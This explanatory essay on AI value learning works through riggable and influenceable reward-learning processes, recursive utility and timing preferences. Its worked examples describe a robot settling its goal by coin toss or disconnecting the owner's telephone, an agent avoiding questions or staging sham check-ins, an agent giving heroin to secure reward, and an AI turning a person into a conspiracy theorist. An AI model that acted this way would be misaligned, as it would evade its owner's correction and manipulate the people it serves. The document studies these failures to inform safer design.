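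A third rule scores each period by the goal in force during that period. The coin's goal applies in periods 0 to 4 and the owner's goal from period 5, so the robot earns a nominal 10 throughout. It tosses the coin immediately but gains nothing by disconnecting the telephone. The true value is 79.5, because the robot does the right job half the time during the wait and always afterwards.

| Rule | What the robot does | Nominal value | True value |
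|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | Compromises until the owner answers | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| First answer is final | Tosses at once | 100 | 50 |
| Last answer is final and scores everything | Tosses, and follows the coin until the owner answers | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| Last answer is final and scores everything | Disconnects the telephone and tosses | 100 | 50 |
| Each period's own goal scores it | Tosses at once and lets the owner answer | 100 | 79.5 |

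Scoring each period by its own goal harms the owner least of the three methods when the robot can block answers. The robot still passes up the compromise, but this loses the owner only 4.1. The result depends on the two jobs earning the same reward and on the robot being able to switch jobs without losing any. If switching from cooking to washing lost a lot of reward, a robot whose coin came up "cook" would have some reason to avoid hearing "wash".

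The rule also gives odd results if the agent can set its own goal directly. *Reward function learning: the value function* gives an example in which levers in the kitchen select the robot's goal. The robot sets its goal to cooking and cooks the pizzas, then sets its goal to washing and washes up the mud, for a total of 1.05. Armstrong calls this agent volatile and doubts that anyone would call it a learner.

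Carroll and colleagues find that the scoring rule matters in a similar way when an AI influences a human's preferences. In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates conspiracy content at −100 per step, and after the change he would rate it at 100. If the rule scores each step by Bob's rating at that step, changing him raises the total score only over three steps or more. If it scores every step by his final rating, changing him raises the score even over a single step. If it scores every step by his initial rating, the system does not change him. Under the same rule, though, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will keep him one and lead him back if he drifts away.

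Unlike a fair coin toss, Bob's case involves a push in one direction, but it shows how fragile the third row of incentives is for the robot. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for a class of problems with two reward functions and a one-way change between them, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon if each step is scored by the current preferences and the change raises the average reward. The cook-or-wash robot has no such reason to keep its owner off the line only because both goals give a reward of 10.

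A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggested a simpler repair, in which the agent chooses each action by its current estimate of the goal and updates the estimate only afterwards. Such an agent gets no credit for changing its goal, so it has no reason to toss the coin. But if it plans ahead, it also prefers not to hear from the owner. By today's even mixture, a robot scores 5 per period once it specialises, whichever job it gets, and 6 per period while it stays undecided. Hearing from the owner in period 5 is therefore worth 54.1, and never hearing is worth 60. Armstrong calls such an agent change-averse, and shows that it also disagrees with its own later self, which will score the future by a different estimate.

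### A matching process that learns honestly

Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same mixture of reward functions after every history. The uninfluenceable process may need a different set of possible environments, but these produce the same observations with the same probabilities. A policy's value depends only on the observations and the mixtures, so the same policies are optimal under both processes. This seems at first to make the coin harmless, because every unriggable agent behaves as some honest learner would.

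The proof works through the agent's steps one at a time and assigns a goal to each deterministic environment, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance once the agent has chosen its actions. There are usually many more of these environments than there are histories, which leaves enough freedom to make the averages come out right. The goals it assigns can be strange. For the child who asks one parent, with all four combinations of answers equally likely, Armstrong and colleagues give this solution, where B is the banker reward function and D is the doctor one:

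| Mother would say | Father would say | Goal in the matching process |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1½B − ½D |
| Banker | Doctor | ½B + ½D |
| Doctor | Banker | ½B + ½D |
| Doctor | Doctor | 1½D − ½B |

Suppose the child asks the mother and she says banker. The first two rows are then equally likely, and their goals average to B. If the child asks the father instead and he says banker, the first and third rows are equally likely, and their goals also average to B. Both parents now provide honest evidence about a fixed fact. But that fact is a blended goal, and in the first row it includes a penalty for success as a doctor that neither parent mentioned.

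Armstrong has also described a matching world without blended goals. A ghost has an opinion about the child's career, waits to see which parent the child approaches, and then possesses that parent and gives the answer. The child's four possible experiences (either parent, either answer) have the same probabilities as before. The child loses nothing by asking the nearer parent, since the ghost would give the same answer through either one.

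The theorem therefore shows that a coin-tossing robot acts like an honest learner of something, but not that this something is what the owner wants. The true value of 50 is unchanged. The probabilities of observations and the rewards attached to them are the same with or without the ghost, so they can't settle whether the robot is learning what the owner wants. Whether the father is as good a source as the mother depends on why the parents say what they say.

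Uninfluenceability doesn't guarantee a good goal either. Armstrong's examples are a process that counts only the infant's answer and one that finds out what the adult wants and then aims for the opposite. Both track facts that the robot can't change. Making the process uninfluenceable removes the incentive to look for a quicker answer, but the designer still has to choose the right fact for the process to track.

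### Why a fair coin does not stay fair

A process that is influenceable but unriggable depends on a coincidence. In the child's case, the mother saying banker and the father saying doctor must be exactly as likely as the reverse. Suppose the child finds the mother's diary and now thinks she will say banker with probability 0.8, while the father's probability stays at 0.5. Asking the mother now leads to banking more often than asking the father does, so the child can steer the result and the process is riggable. If a ghost controlled both answers, finding the ghost's diary would change both probabilities together, and the process would stay unriggable.

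The formal definition already covers this case, because it requires the expected mixture to be independent of policy from every partial history. If finding the diary is possible, the process was riggable from the start, but a designer who left the diary out of the model would have certified it as unriggable.

The robot's coin has the same weakness. Say the neighbour, who is right 80% of the time, mentions that the owner probably wants cooking. The robot's learning process still relies only on the coin or the owner's answer, but the robot can use the tip to predict that answer. It will end up with cooking 80% of the time if it waits for the owner and 50% of the time if it tosses the coin.

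The tip also makes the toss more harmful. A robot that cooks until the owner answers now expects 8 per period during the wait, for a total of 91.8. The coin is still worth a nominal 100, so the robot still tosses, and the true value is still 50. The owner's loss has grown from 33.6 to 41.8. A designer could restore the balance with a coin that lands on "cook" 80% of the time, but the next tip would upset it again. That coin would also match the owner's wish only 68% of the time, for a true value of 68, while the robot could get 80 by always cooking.

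*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes uninfluenceability as, roughly, unriggability that survives all background information about the universe. Armstrong had approached the same idea in an earlier post, *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death*, about an AI that is unsure whether to value cake or death. It has one chance to produce one or the other. One is easy and certain to succeed, the other is hard and succeeds one time in ten, and the AI doesn't know which is which. Its expected score is 0.275. It then overhears somebody it trusts say that the right goal is the hard one. Cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so a test of average goals would show no change, but the AI can now expect at most 0.1.

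Armstrong inferred that the AI would want to avoid hearing the remark. A commenter objected that an ordinary Bayesian agent doesn't avoid bad news, because its expectations already account for it. Armstrong replied that an agent which updates its own values lacks this protection for statements that mix values with facts, unless its designers build it in. The proposed remedy extended the test to these mixed statements, so that the agent's choice of action may not change the expected probability of any claim about the right goal combined with facts the agent can't affect.

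The extended test detects the fair coin. The owner's wish is a fact the robot can't affect, so "the robot's goal is the job the owner wants" is a mixed statement of the required kind. The probability that this statement will be true is one if the robot waits for the owner and one half if it tosses the coin.

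## Do some objectives prize early answers for their own sake?

The cook-or-wash robot maximises an expected sum of discounted rewards, so learning its goal earlier helps it only if it can act on the answer. Under some other objectives, an agent will give up reward to learn a result early even when it cannot act on it. Kreps and Porteus (1978) developed the basic theory in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*.

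Suppose your consumption this period and next is already fixed, and a coin toss will decide whether you live well or badly from then on. You can have the coin tossed next period or the period after. Under standard expected utility, you would be indifferent between the two. Kreps and Porteus set out conditions for reasonable choice that allow you to prefer one, and showed that a single utility function over streams of payoffs can't always describe the resulting choices.

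### How the recursion works

Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, writes these preferences as

V(t) = u + β φ⁻¹(E φ(V(t+1))).

V(t) is the value of the stream from period t onwards, u is the utility of the current payoff, and β is the discount factor, which earlier formulas wrote as γ. The agent may not yet know V(t+1), so we apply the function φ to each possible V(t+1), take the average (E stands for the expectation), and apply the inverse function φ⁻¹ to convert the average back into ordinary units of value. This gives the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent values as much as the uncertain V(t+1). We then discount it and add u.

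If φ is linear, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel and V is the ordinary expected discounted sum. If φ is concave, the certainty equivalent is lower than the average and the agent is risk-averse. In each period the agent applies φ to whatever it will learn by the next period, so changing when an announcement is made changes which quantities φ is applied to.

For example, an agent might not discount, have utility equal to its payoff, and use the logarithm as φ. Its certainty equivalent for two equally likely amounts is then the square root of their product. The agent gets nothing in period 0, 4 for certain in period 1, and either 1 or 16 with equal probability in period 2.

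If the agent learns the result only in period 2, then in period 1 it faces the gamble between 1 and 16, which is worth √(1 × 16) = 4. Adding the sure 4 gives 8. If it learns the result at the start of period 1, the stream is then worth either 4 + 1 = 5 or 4 + 16 = 20. In period 0, the gamble between these is worth √(5 × 20) = 10.

The average total payoff is 12.5 in both cases, and the agent makes no choices in either. But under a logarithm, the ratio between outcomes matters. With late news, the good outcome of the gamble is sixteen times the bad one. With early news, the agent adds the sure 4 to both outcomes first, so the good one is only four times the bad one. The stream is therefore worth 10 with early news and 8 with late news, and the agent would give up as much as a fifth of every payoff to hear one period sooner.

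### Which agents prefer early news?

*Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (Lu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of the general rule. Let y be the utility of next period's payoff and x the uncertain value of everything after that. With early news, the agent applies φ to y + βx, while with late news it applies φ to x alone, then discounts the result and adds y. It prefers early news if φ makes it less averse to the risk in x when applied to y + βx than when applied to x alone.

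To measure this, let A(x) = −φ″(x)/φ′(x), the Arrow–Pratt index, which is larger the more sharply φ bends downwards at x. The agent always prefers early news, or is indifferent, if

βA(βx + y) ≤ A(x) for all x and y.

If the inequality is always reversed, the agent prefers late news. Stanca credits the condition to Tomasz Strzalecki. For the logarithm, A(x) = 1/x, and the condition holds because β/(βx + y) can't exceed 1/x when y is positive.

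Chew and Epstein explain that the timing preference depends on how today's value varies with the expected utility of the future. If that relationship is convex, early news is better on average. The argument closely parallels Good's theorem on free information, where the convexity comes from the agent's freedom to choose a different action for each result. Here it comes from φ, so the preference for early news holds even if the agent has no choice of action.

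When φ is linear, A is zero everywhere and the agent is indifferent. The most common alternative in economics is Epstein–Zin utility, named after Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin, which uses

u(c) = c^ρ/ρ and φ(x) = (1/α)(ρx)^(α/ρ).

The parameter α sets relative risk aversion (RRA), which equals 1 − α and measures how much the agent dislikes gambles over a given proportion of what it has. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how readily the agent shifts consumption between periods when the reward for waiting changes. An agent with a high EIS doesn't much mind consumption that varies over time. Ordinary power utility sets α equal to ρ, which forces RRA to equal 1/EIS and makes φ linear.

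An Epstein–Zin agent prefers early news if its relative risk aversion (RRA) is greater than the inverse of its elasticity of intertemporal substitution (1/EIS). Roughly, it dislikes differences between possible outcomes more than differences between periods. The agent with the logarithm is a limiting case, with an RRA of 1 and an infinite EIS, so 1/EIS is zero.

With a risk-averse exponential φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), where θ > 0, A is 1/θ at every x, so the condition becomes β/θ ≤ 1/θ. Without discounting, the two sides are equal and the agent is indifferent to when the news arrives, because adding a sure amount to a gamble raises this agent's certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. With discounting, the agent prefers early news. Let θ = 10 and β = 0.9, and value the sure 4 and the later gamble from just before period 1. The stream is worth 9.53 with early news and 9.33 with late news. With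 early news, the discount shrinks the gamble before φ is applied, and an exponential agent is proportionally less averse to small gambles than to large ones. For the risk-seeking version, φ(x) = exp(x/θ), the same stream is worth 13.77 with early news and 13.97 with late news.

| Form of φ | No discounting | With discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (expected discounted sum) | Indifferent | Indifferent |
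| Epstein–Zin, RRA above 1/EIS | Early | Early |
| Epstein–Zin, RRA below 1/EIS | Late | Late |
| Exponential, risk-averse | Indifferent | Early |
| Exponential, risk-seeking | Indifferent | Late |

The Epstein–Zin rows assume that the agent receives something while it waits. If y is zero, the two sides of the condition are equal and the agent doesn't care about the date.

### Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

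Standard reinforcement learning maximises an expected discounted sum and so belongs in the first row. But researchers also use the exponential form, usually under the name of entropic risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, trace it to Howard and Matheson's work in 1972 and describe it as the most widely used risk measure in this area. It values a random reward X at

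−(1/k) ln E[exp(−kX)],

where k is the risk parameter and equals 1/θ. For small k this is roughly the average reward minus k/2 times the variance.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) describes two ways to build an objective from the entropic risk measure. The static method applies the measure once, to the total discounted reward, while the recursive method applies it at every step to the value of what comes next. A static objective depends only on how likely each total is, so the timing of news doesn't matter if the agent can't act on it. The recursive objective is Stanca's recursion with an exponential φ, so a risk-averse agent that discounts will prefer early news.

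Researchers have a practical reason to choose the recursive version. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that under the static objective the effective risk parameter changes at each step, so the best policy may have to change over time too. Evan Porteus avoided this in 1975 by keeping the parameter constant. *Beyond Expectation* (2026) shows that the parameter shrinks by the discount factor at each step in the static version but stays fixed in the recursive one. Keeping it fixed can only lower the value for a risk-averse agent. In the numerical example, the static objective gives 9.53 no matter when the news arrives, while the recursive one gives 9.33 if the news is late. The agent's preference for early news is therefore a side effect of researchers keeping the equations the same at every step.

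A designer could also choose the recursive form because it keeps the agent's later assessments of risk consistent with its earlier ones. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) gives this consistency as the form's main attraction, although such measures are hard to interpret. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) allows a negative risk parameter, which makes the agent risk-seeking. That agent would prefer late news, by the condition above.

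*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) studies a wider family of recursive objectives. One member is conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst half. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by a positive constant, changes this measure in the same way. The timing of a single announcement therefore doesn't affect how an agent using the measure recursively values a gamble, but splitting the news into pieces can lower that value. Suppose the agent gets 10 unless two fair coins both land tails, in which case it gets 0. If it sees both coins at once, the worst half of the outcomes averages 5. If it sees them one at a time, the gamble is worth 0 after a first tails, because the worst half of the remaining outcomes is a second tails. A first tails is itself the worst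 half of the first coin's outcomes, so the agent values the whole gamble at 0.

Artificial agents can also use Epstein–Zin objectives. Ren and Stachurski (2020), in *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, prove that an optimal policy exists for a broad class of decision problems and that repeatedly updating the value function finds it. *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* (2026) applies neural networks to problems that are too large for older methods. A designer still has to check that the recursion defines a value. Montrucchio and Stanca (2026), in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility*, show that it may have no solution or several, and that in one standard economic model a rise of about 5% in consumption growth is enough to remove the solution.

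A designer might also arrive at such an objective while trying to make an agent cautious about errors in its model of the world. Ren and Stachurski note that the equation for a risk-sensitive agent often also describes a robust controller, which plans against unfavourable errors in its model. Stanca extends this link to a wider class of preferences that includes Epstein–Zin. These agents behave as if they feared their probabilities were wrong, and a preference for early news can come with that caution.

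### How large is the preference?

In finance, economists use Epstein–Zin utility to explain why shares have earned so much more than bonds. One influential account, the long-run risks model that Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron published in 2004, assumes that consumption growth has a small component that persists for years. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) asked what the model's usual parameters imply about timing in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*

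They define the timing premium as the largest fraction of consumption, now and in every later period, that a person would give up to have all risk about their lifetime consumption resolved next month. The person can't use the information to change anything. If the consumption stream has utility U with gradual news and U* with early news, the premium is 1 − U/U*. In the example above, U is 8 and U* is 10, so the premium is 20%.

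| Model of consumption growth | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risks, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1 | 20% or 27% |
| Long-run risks, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% |
| Long-run risks, changing volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% |
| Independent growth each month | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% or 9.5% |
| Rare disasters, constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
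| Rare disasters, persistent changes in probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

The premium is largest when shocks persist, because early news then reveals much more about the rest of a person's life. In the independent-growth model, the premium is negative when 1/EIS exceeds RRA. With an EIS of 0.1 and an RRA of 5, for example, the person would pay 0.8% to get the news later.

Epstein and colleagues find the large premiums implausible. They can't see why anyone would give up a quarter of their lifetime consumption for information they can't use. They acknowledge that this judgement comes from introspection, but economists also use introspection to rule out extreme levels of risk aversion.

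One justification they consider is that the person is making some hidden plan that benefits from early news, as in the induced preferences that Kreps and Porteus studied in 1979. They accept this in principle but want a concrete account of how it could produce such a large premium.

The other is anxiety, since someone might pay a lot to avoid years of worry. But if a person dislikes waiting in suspense, their willingness to take the same gamble will change as the result gets closer, because the wait is shorter. Recursive utility rules out this kind of inconsistency, so anxiety can't justify the premium in these models, though it may explain why real people want early news.

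Epstein regards the premium as a drawback of being able to set risk aversion and willingness to shift consumption over time separately. The designer of an artificial agent may choose both parameters for good reasons and still end up with an agent that gives up a lot for news it can't use, because Epstein–Zin utility has no third parameter to control the agent's attitude to the timing of news.

### What people do in experiments

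Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) measured timing premiums directly in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*. They brought 61 people into a laboratory for sessions spread over five weeks. A coin toss would decide whether they spent most of the last session watching YouTube or moving sliders on a screen. In one option the toss took place at the end of the first session, and in the other at the start of the last. By varying the amount of work in the middle session, they found how much YouTube time each person would give up to learn the result sooner.

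The average premium was 4.52%. Most participants were indifferent, a minority strongly preferred early news, and nobody strongly preferred late news. The researchers also used measurements of each person's attitudes to risk and time to calculate the premium that Epstein–Zin utility predicts. These predictions had no significant correlation with the premiums people were willing to pay. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) reports that in the published version from 2022, about 40% of participants were indifferent and the correlation was negative.

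We can't infer what people would pay to learn their whole future from a premium for five weeks' notice of a dull session. But the lack of a positive correlation is a problem for the theory at any scale, because under the theory attitudes to risk and time determine the premium.

In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) found that students' preference for an early answer depended on how many boxes held prizes. Each of 125 students picked one of three boxes and won $10 if it held a prize. They could have their own box opened first, which settled the matter, or last, so that the news came gradually. When only one box held a prize, most students chose gradual news, which would first either raise their chance of winning from one third to one half or reduce it to zero. When two boxes held prizes, gradual news would first either guarantee a win or lower their chance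 from two thirds to one half, and students were more inclined to find out at once.

Kreps–Porteus utility can't produce this pattern. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and an even chance that remains after the first box is worth w, then with one prize, immediate news is worth 1/3 and gradual news 2w/3. With two prizes, immediate news is worth 2/3 and gradual news 1/3 + 2w/3. In both cases immediate news is better exactly when w is below one half, so someone who prefers it in one case must prefer it in the other. Gul and colleagues suggest that people give extra weight to the best and worst moments along the way.

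Other experiments also give mixed results. Gul and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Florian Zimmermann in which three dice determined whether people won. About 45% wanted all the dice rolled on the first day, 31% wanted one roll a day for three days, and 24% wanted all three rolls on the last day. Gul and colleagues also cite Kirby Nielsen's finding that people are keener on early news when the outcome already exists but they haven't seen it than when chance has yet to decide it, as with an untossed coin. An owner's unspoken wish is an outcome that already exists.

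Lu and colleagues studied decisions made outside the laboratory by Harold Zuercher, a bus fleet manager who had to choose when to replace engines. Economists have used the records of these decisions since the 1980s. Replacing an engine costs a known amount now and resolves the uncertainty about its failure sooner. The estimates suggest that Zuercher probably preferred late resolution. This result covers one manager and depends on a particular model, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone prefers early resolution. Lu and colleagues consider the experimental evidence inconclusive and suspect that the preference depends heavily on context. For example, patients may prefer to put off news of a fatal disease.

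### One coin for every period, or a new coin each time

When news comes early, good or bad outcomes often also persist across periods, which a risk-averse agent dislikes. Stanca compares a single coin toss that fixes consumption in every later period with a fresh toss in each period. The single toss reveals everything at once, but a bad first period is then followed by more bad periods. With fresh tosses, good and bad periods can offset each other.

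Suppose the agent with the logarithm gets either 1 or 16 in each of two periods. If one coin toss decides both payoffs, the total is 2 or 32, which is worth √(2 × 32) = 8 to the agent. If each period has its own toss, the second is worth √(1 × 16) = 4 in advance. After the first toss, the agent's position is therefore worth either 1 + 4 = 5 or 16 + 4 = 20, which makes the whole gamble worth √(5 × 20) = 10. The agent prefers separate tosses, even though it would also give up some of its payoff for early news about any given gamble.

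Stanca calls this correlation aversion. The main theorem shows that, for a φ that favours early news at every discount factor, correlation aversion holds exactly when φ is concave and its relative risk aversion never falls as value rises. The usual Epstein–Zin forms meet this condition. Stanca also calculates that an investor in the long-run risks model with an EIS of 1 would give up about 30% of their wealth to remove all persistence from consumption growth when RRA is 7.5, and about 40% when it is 10.

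These figures also look too high. In experiments by Kirsten Rohde and Xiao Yu, people showed a level of correlation aversion that Stanca can match with an RRA of only about 1 to 1.2. Stanca proposes a more flexible φ that partly separates risk aversion from the wish for early news, so an agent could be quite risk-averse but have little interest in useless information.

### Can a designer remove the preference?

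A linear φ is the simplest way to remove the timing preference, but it ties the agent's attitude to risk to its attitude to uneven payoffs over time. Kubler and colleagues describe three properties that economists would like a model of choice to have: the agent carries out its own plans, its attitudes to risk and time can be adjusted separately, and it can be indifferent to the timing of news. No standard model has all three in every situation. Chew and Epstein had already shown that, under mild conditions, an agent with consistent plans and no timing preference must maximise expected utility.

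In 1978, Selden and Stux proposed an alternative that does not guarantee consistent plans. It calculates a certainty equivalent for each future date separately, from today's standpoint, and adds them up. The total depends only on the probability of each payoff at each date, so early news has no value in itself.

The agent may later abandon its own plan. Suppose a fair coin is tossed at the start of period 1. If it lands tails, the agent gets 1 in that period and 16 in the next. If it lands heads, the agent can choose either 9 and then 1, or 4 and then 4. If the agent doesn't discount and uses a logarithm for risk, then before the toss, planning to take 4 and 4 is worth √(4 × 1) + √(4 × 16) = 10, while planning to take 9 and 1 is worth √(9 × 1) + √(1 × 16) = 7. The agent therefore plans to take 4 and 4. But after heads it faces no more risk, so it switches to 9 and 1, which total 10 rather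 than 8.

Kubler and colleagues show that the conflict disappears for some problems of saving and investing. The agent must have certain power-form preferences, and its best portfolio must have the same certainty-equivalent return in every situation that could arise at a given date. When this isn't quite true, the welfare loss from the inconsistency can still be small. In their simulations with a relative risk aversion of 10, the loss is very small if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is at most 0.5, and about 4% if it is 1.5. A robot's tasks may not have the structure of an investment problem, though.

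### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Economists developed this theory for people who know what they want but not what they will get. No published work seems to apply it to an agent's uncertainty about its own goal, so the following argument is a derivation from Stanca's recursion, not an established result.

Suppose a robot will run errands in period 1 that are worth 4 whatever its goal is. In period 2 it will hand over work it has already finished, which scores 16 if the goal is cooking and 1 if the goal is washing. The two goals are equally likely, and the robot can't change any of this. If it has the logarithmic objective, the stream is worth 8 when the owner reveals the goal in period 2 and 10 when the owner reveals it in period 1. The robot would give up about 1.5 of the 4 points to learn the goal a period sooner, while a robot that maximised its expected total would give up nothing.

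If the robot tosses a coin in period 1 and its learning process tracks only what the owner wants, cooking and washing remain equally likely and the stream is still worth 8. The robot would therefore give up some reward to make a telephone call, but none to toss a coin.

If the learning process counts the coin as an answer, the robot's stream is worth either 5 or 20 after the toss, so the toss is worth as much to it as the call. Recursive utility can therefore give an agent a reason to hurry, but the agent will settle its goal arbitrarily only if its learning process is also influenceable. An influenceable process alone can lead to this when the agent has work to plan, and adding recursive utility means the agent may toss the coin even with nothing to plan. The owner here loses only what the robot spends on the toss, since the work is already finished, but would lose more if the robot went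 on to choose jobs by the result.

The original cook-or-wash robot has no preference of this kind, whatever its φ. It can earn 10 per period under either goal, so it doesn't find out whether its future is good or bad when it learns its goal. Chew and Epstein make the same point with a student who is about to spend a month in France. The student may care whether an exam result arrives before or after the trip. But if a job offer has come from one of two equally attractive universities, the student has much less reason to care when they find out which.

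To create the preference, we have to make one goal more rewarding than the other. Suppose washing is worth only 5 per period. The robot must run errands worth 6 per period for five periods, and then it does the job the owner wants. The discount factor is 0.9. With a logarithmic φ, the stream is worth 67.3 if the robot knows its goal from the start and 66.3 if it finds out in period 5, a difference of about 0.9 before rounding. Raising the robot's RRA to 10 increases the difference to about 1.8. Both differences are small next to the 16.4 that the original robot gained from being able to plan. The ratio depends on the payoffs, but it suggests that the usefulness of an early answer will often be a stronger reason to hurry than a preference for early answers for their own sake.

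The recursion assumes that the agent knows each payoff when it arrives. This is true of ordinary consumption, but a robot that doesn't know its goal may not know what its work has earned. The calculation of 8 and 10 assumes that the owner reveals the goal by the time the work is scored. If the designer instead records the expected score whenever the goal is still unknown, the finished work counts as a certain 8.5. The stream is then worth 12.5 if the robot learns its goal only after period 2, and the robot would rather not learn it sooner.

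A robot that would give something up to get early answers may still not want to fix its goal permanently. Suppose each period is scored by the goal the robot has at the time, and the robot earns 16 in a period when its goal is cooking and 1 when it is washing. If a fair coin can set the goal, the calculation is the same as for Stanca's two kinds of toss. Over two periods, the robot values a single toss that fixes its goal throughout at 8 and a new toss each period at 10, so it would rather have its goal set at random each period.

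## When would an agent rather steer the answer or not hear it?

The cook-or-wash robot earns 10 per period whichever job turns out to be right, so it has no reason to prefer either answer. Most pairs of goals are less evenly matched. A learning process is riggable if the agent can change the process's expected result. When the process is riggable and one goal yields more reward than the other, the agent has a reason to end up with that goal. This sometimes leads it to ask a question it could have skipped, and sometimes to avoid asking at all.

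Armstrong and colleagues tested two riggable cases in their grid with the two parents. In these cases, the money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. They again compared the standard agent, which accepts the first answer it hears, with the agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say.

### Asking a question with a known answer

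In one case, the agent knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The agent that goes by what the mother would say therefore already knows its goal, so it steps north to the money and scores 9.9.

The standard agent knows the same facts, but its learning process counts only answers it has heard. If it went straight to the money, its goal would still be an even mixture, and the trip would be worth 4.9. So it walks to the mother, hears "banker", walks back and takes the money. This takes five turns and scores 9.5.

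The detour lowers the agent's score by 0.4 and gives it no information. It is a waste under either goal, since without it a banker would score 9.9 instead of 9.5 and a doctor −0.1 instead of −0.5. An observer might still take the detour for good behaviour, because the agent appears to check with a human before acting.

### Leaving the question unasked

In the other case, both parents will say "doctor", and the agent knows this too. The standard agent would score 0.7 if it asked the father and then fetched the stethoscope. If it takes the money without asking anyone, its goal stays half "banker" and it scores a nominal 4.9, so it does that. Taking the money is worth −0.1 by the mother's standard, while the other agent goes straight to the stethoscope and gets 0.9.

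This agent could settle its goal in one step, but it chooses not to because it is too pessimistic about hearing "banker". Suppose the parents always agree and the agent gives "banker" probability q. Asking the father is worth 0.7 + 9q and not asking is worth 4.9, so the agent asks only if q is above about 0.47. In the experiments where "banker" and "doctor" were equally likely, the standard agent did ask, but it would have stopped if q had been slightly lower.

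The problem comes from the default, which leaves an agent that has asked nobody with an even mixture of goals, even if it is certain that the answer would be "doctor". If the default matched the agent's own forecast of the answer, the agent would gain nothing by not asking.

Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that humans can modify while it runs to be riggable. That includes most setups where people correct an agent as it works, because the agent's behaviour affects which corrections they make.

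### Worse under every candidate goal

Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if every outcome of the first scores lower than every outcome of the second, under every reward function that the process might select. In their simplest example, the child again knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child doesn't have to walk anywhere, but asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under both goals, so asking the father is better under either goal. The child asks the mother anyway, because that gives a score of 9 as a banker, while asking the father gives a score of 1 as a doctor.

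A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gave a more alarming version. The designers have made sure that asking a human before doing something always scores higher than just doing it. The agent is deciding whether to give someone heroin. If it doesn't ask, it will see the person's ecstasy and adopt a reward function that gives 5 for giving the drug without asking and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will adopt a reward function that gives −1 for giving the drug without asking and 1 for asking. Asking is better by 2 under both reward functions, but the agent compares the 5 it would get by not asking with the 1 it would get by asking, so it gives the heroin.

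An agent that maximises the value of an unriggable process never chooses a plan that another plan beats with certainty. When one plan beats another with certainty, there is a threshold for each goal that is below every result of the better plan and above every result of the worse one. Because the process is unriggable, both plans lead to the same average goal, and so to the same average threshold. The better plan's expected score is above this average threshold and the worse plan's is below it, so the agent doesn't choose the worse plan.

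The main theorem says that a process is riggable exactly when we can relabel its reward functions so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling keeps the way the process learns but changes the payoffs that each goal stands for, in a way that preserves mixtures. The proof finds the last point at which the agent's choice of action still shifts its expected goal, and assigns payoffs there. In the simplest case they look like this:

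| Action | Goal that the process then selects | Score under goal X | Score under goal Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | X | 1 | −1 |
| Right | Y | 2 | 0 |

The agent goes left because that scores 1 under goal X, while going right would score 0 under goal Y. But if we score both actions under the same goal, whether X or Y, going right scores 1 more than going left.

Not every riggable agent throws reward away. The agent that refused to ask its parents, for example, took the best possible route for a banker. Whether a riggable process leads to pure waste depends on the payoffs, so a designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can't rule it out.

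The words "with certainty" are also needed. Suppose asking the owner and then doing the job they name scores 10 under the goal they name and −20 under the other. If the two answers are equally likely, this plan averages −5 under each goal, which is worse than doing nothing. But the −20 always comes from the goal the owner didn't name, so an agent scored by the named goal always gets 10. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* uses a similar case to show that a good learner may reasonably choose a plan that scores worse on average under every goal.

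### When indecision looks safe

Risk aversion can also make an agent prefer to stay uncertain about its goal, even if it can't influence the answer. This case, too, is derived from Stanca's recursion and is not a published result.

Suppose the robot's options score as follows:

| Action | Score if the goal is cooking | Score if the goal is washing | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 16 | −4 | 6 |
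| Wash | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compromise | 13 | 1 | 7 |

If the robot settles its goal, it has an equal chance of scoring 16 or 1. If it stays unsettled, its learning process scores its work by the average of the two reward functions, so the compromise is certain to score 7.

Settling gives the robot an even chance of scoring 16 or 1. A robot that maximises its expected score values this at 8.5, so it settles. A robot with a logarithmic φ values it at √(16 × 1) = 4, so it stays unsettled and would give up as much as 3 points to do so. Much milder risk aversion also keeps the robot unsettled. With a relative risk aversion of only 0.35, it values settling at just under the 7 points that staying unsettled is worth.

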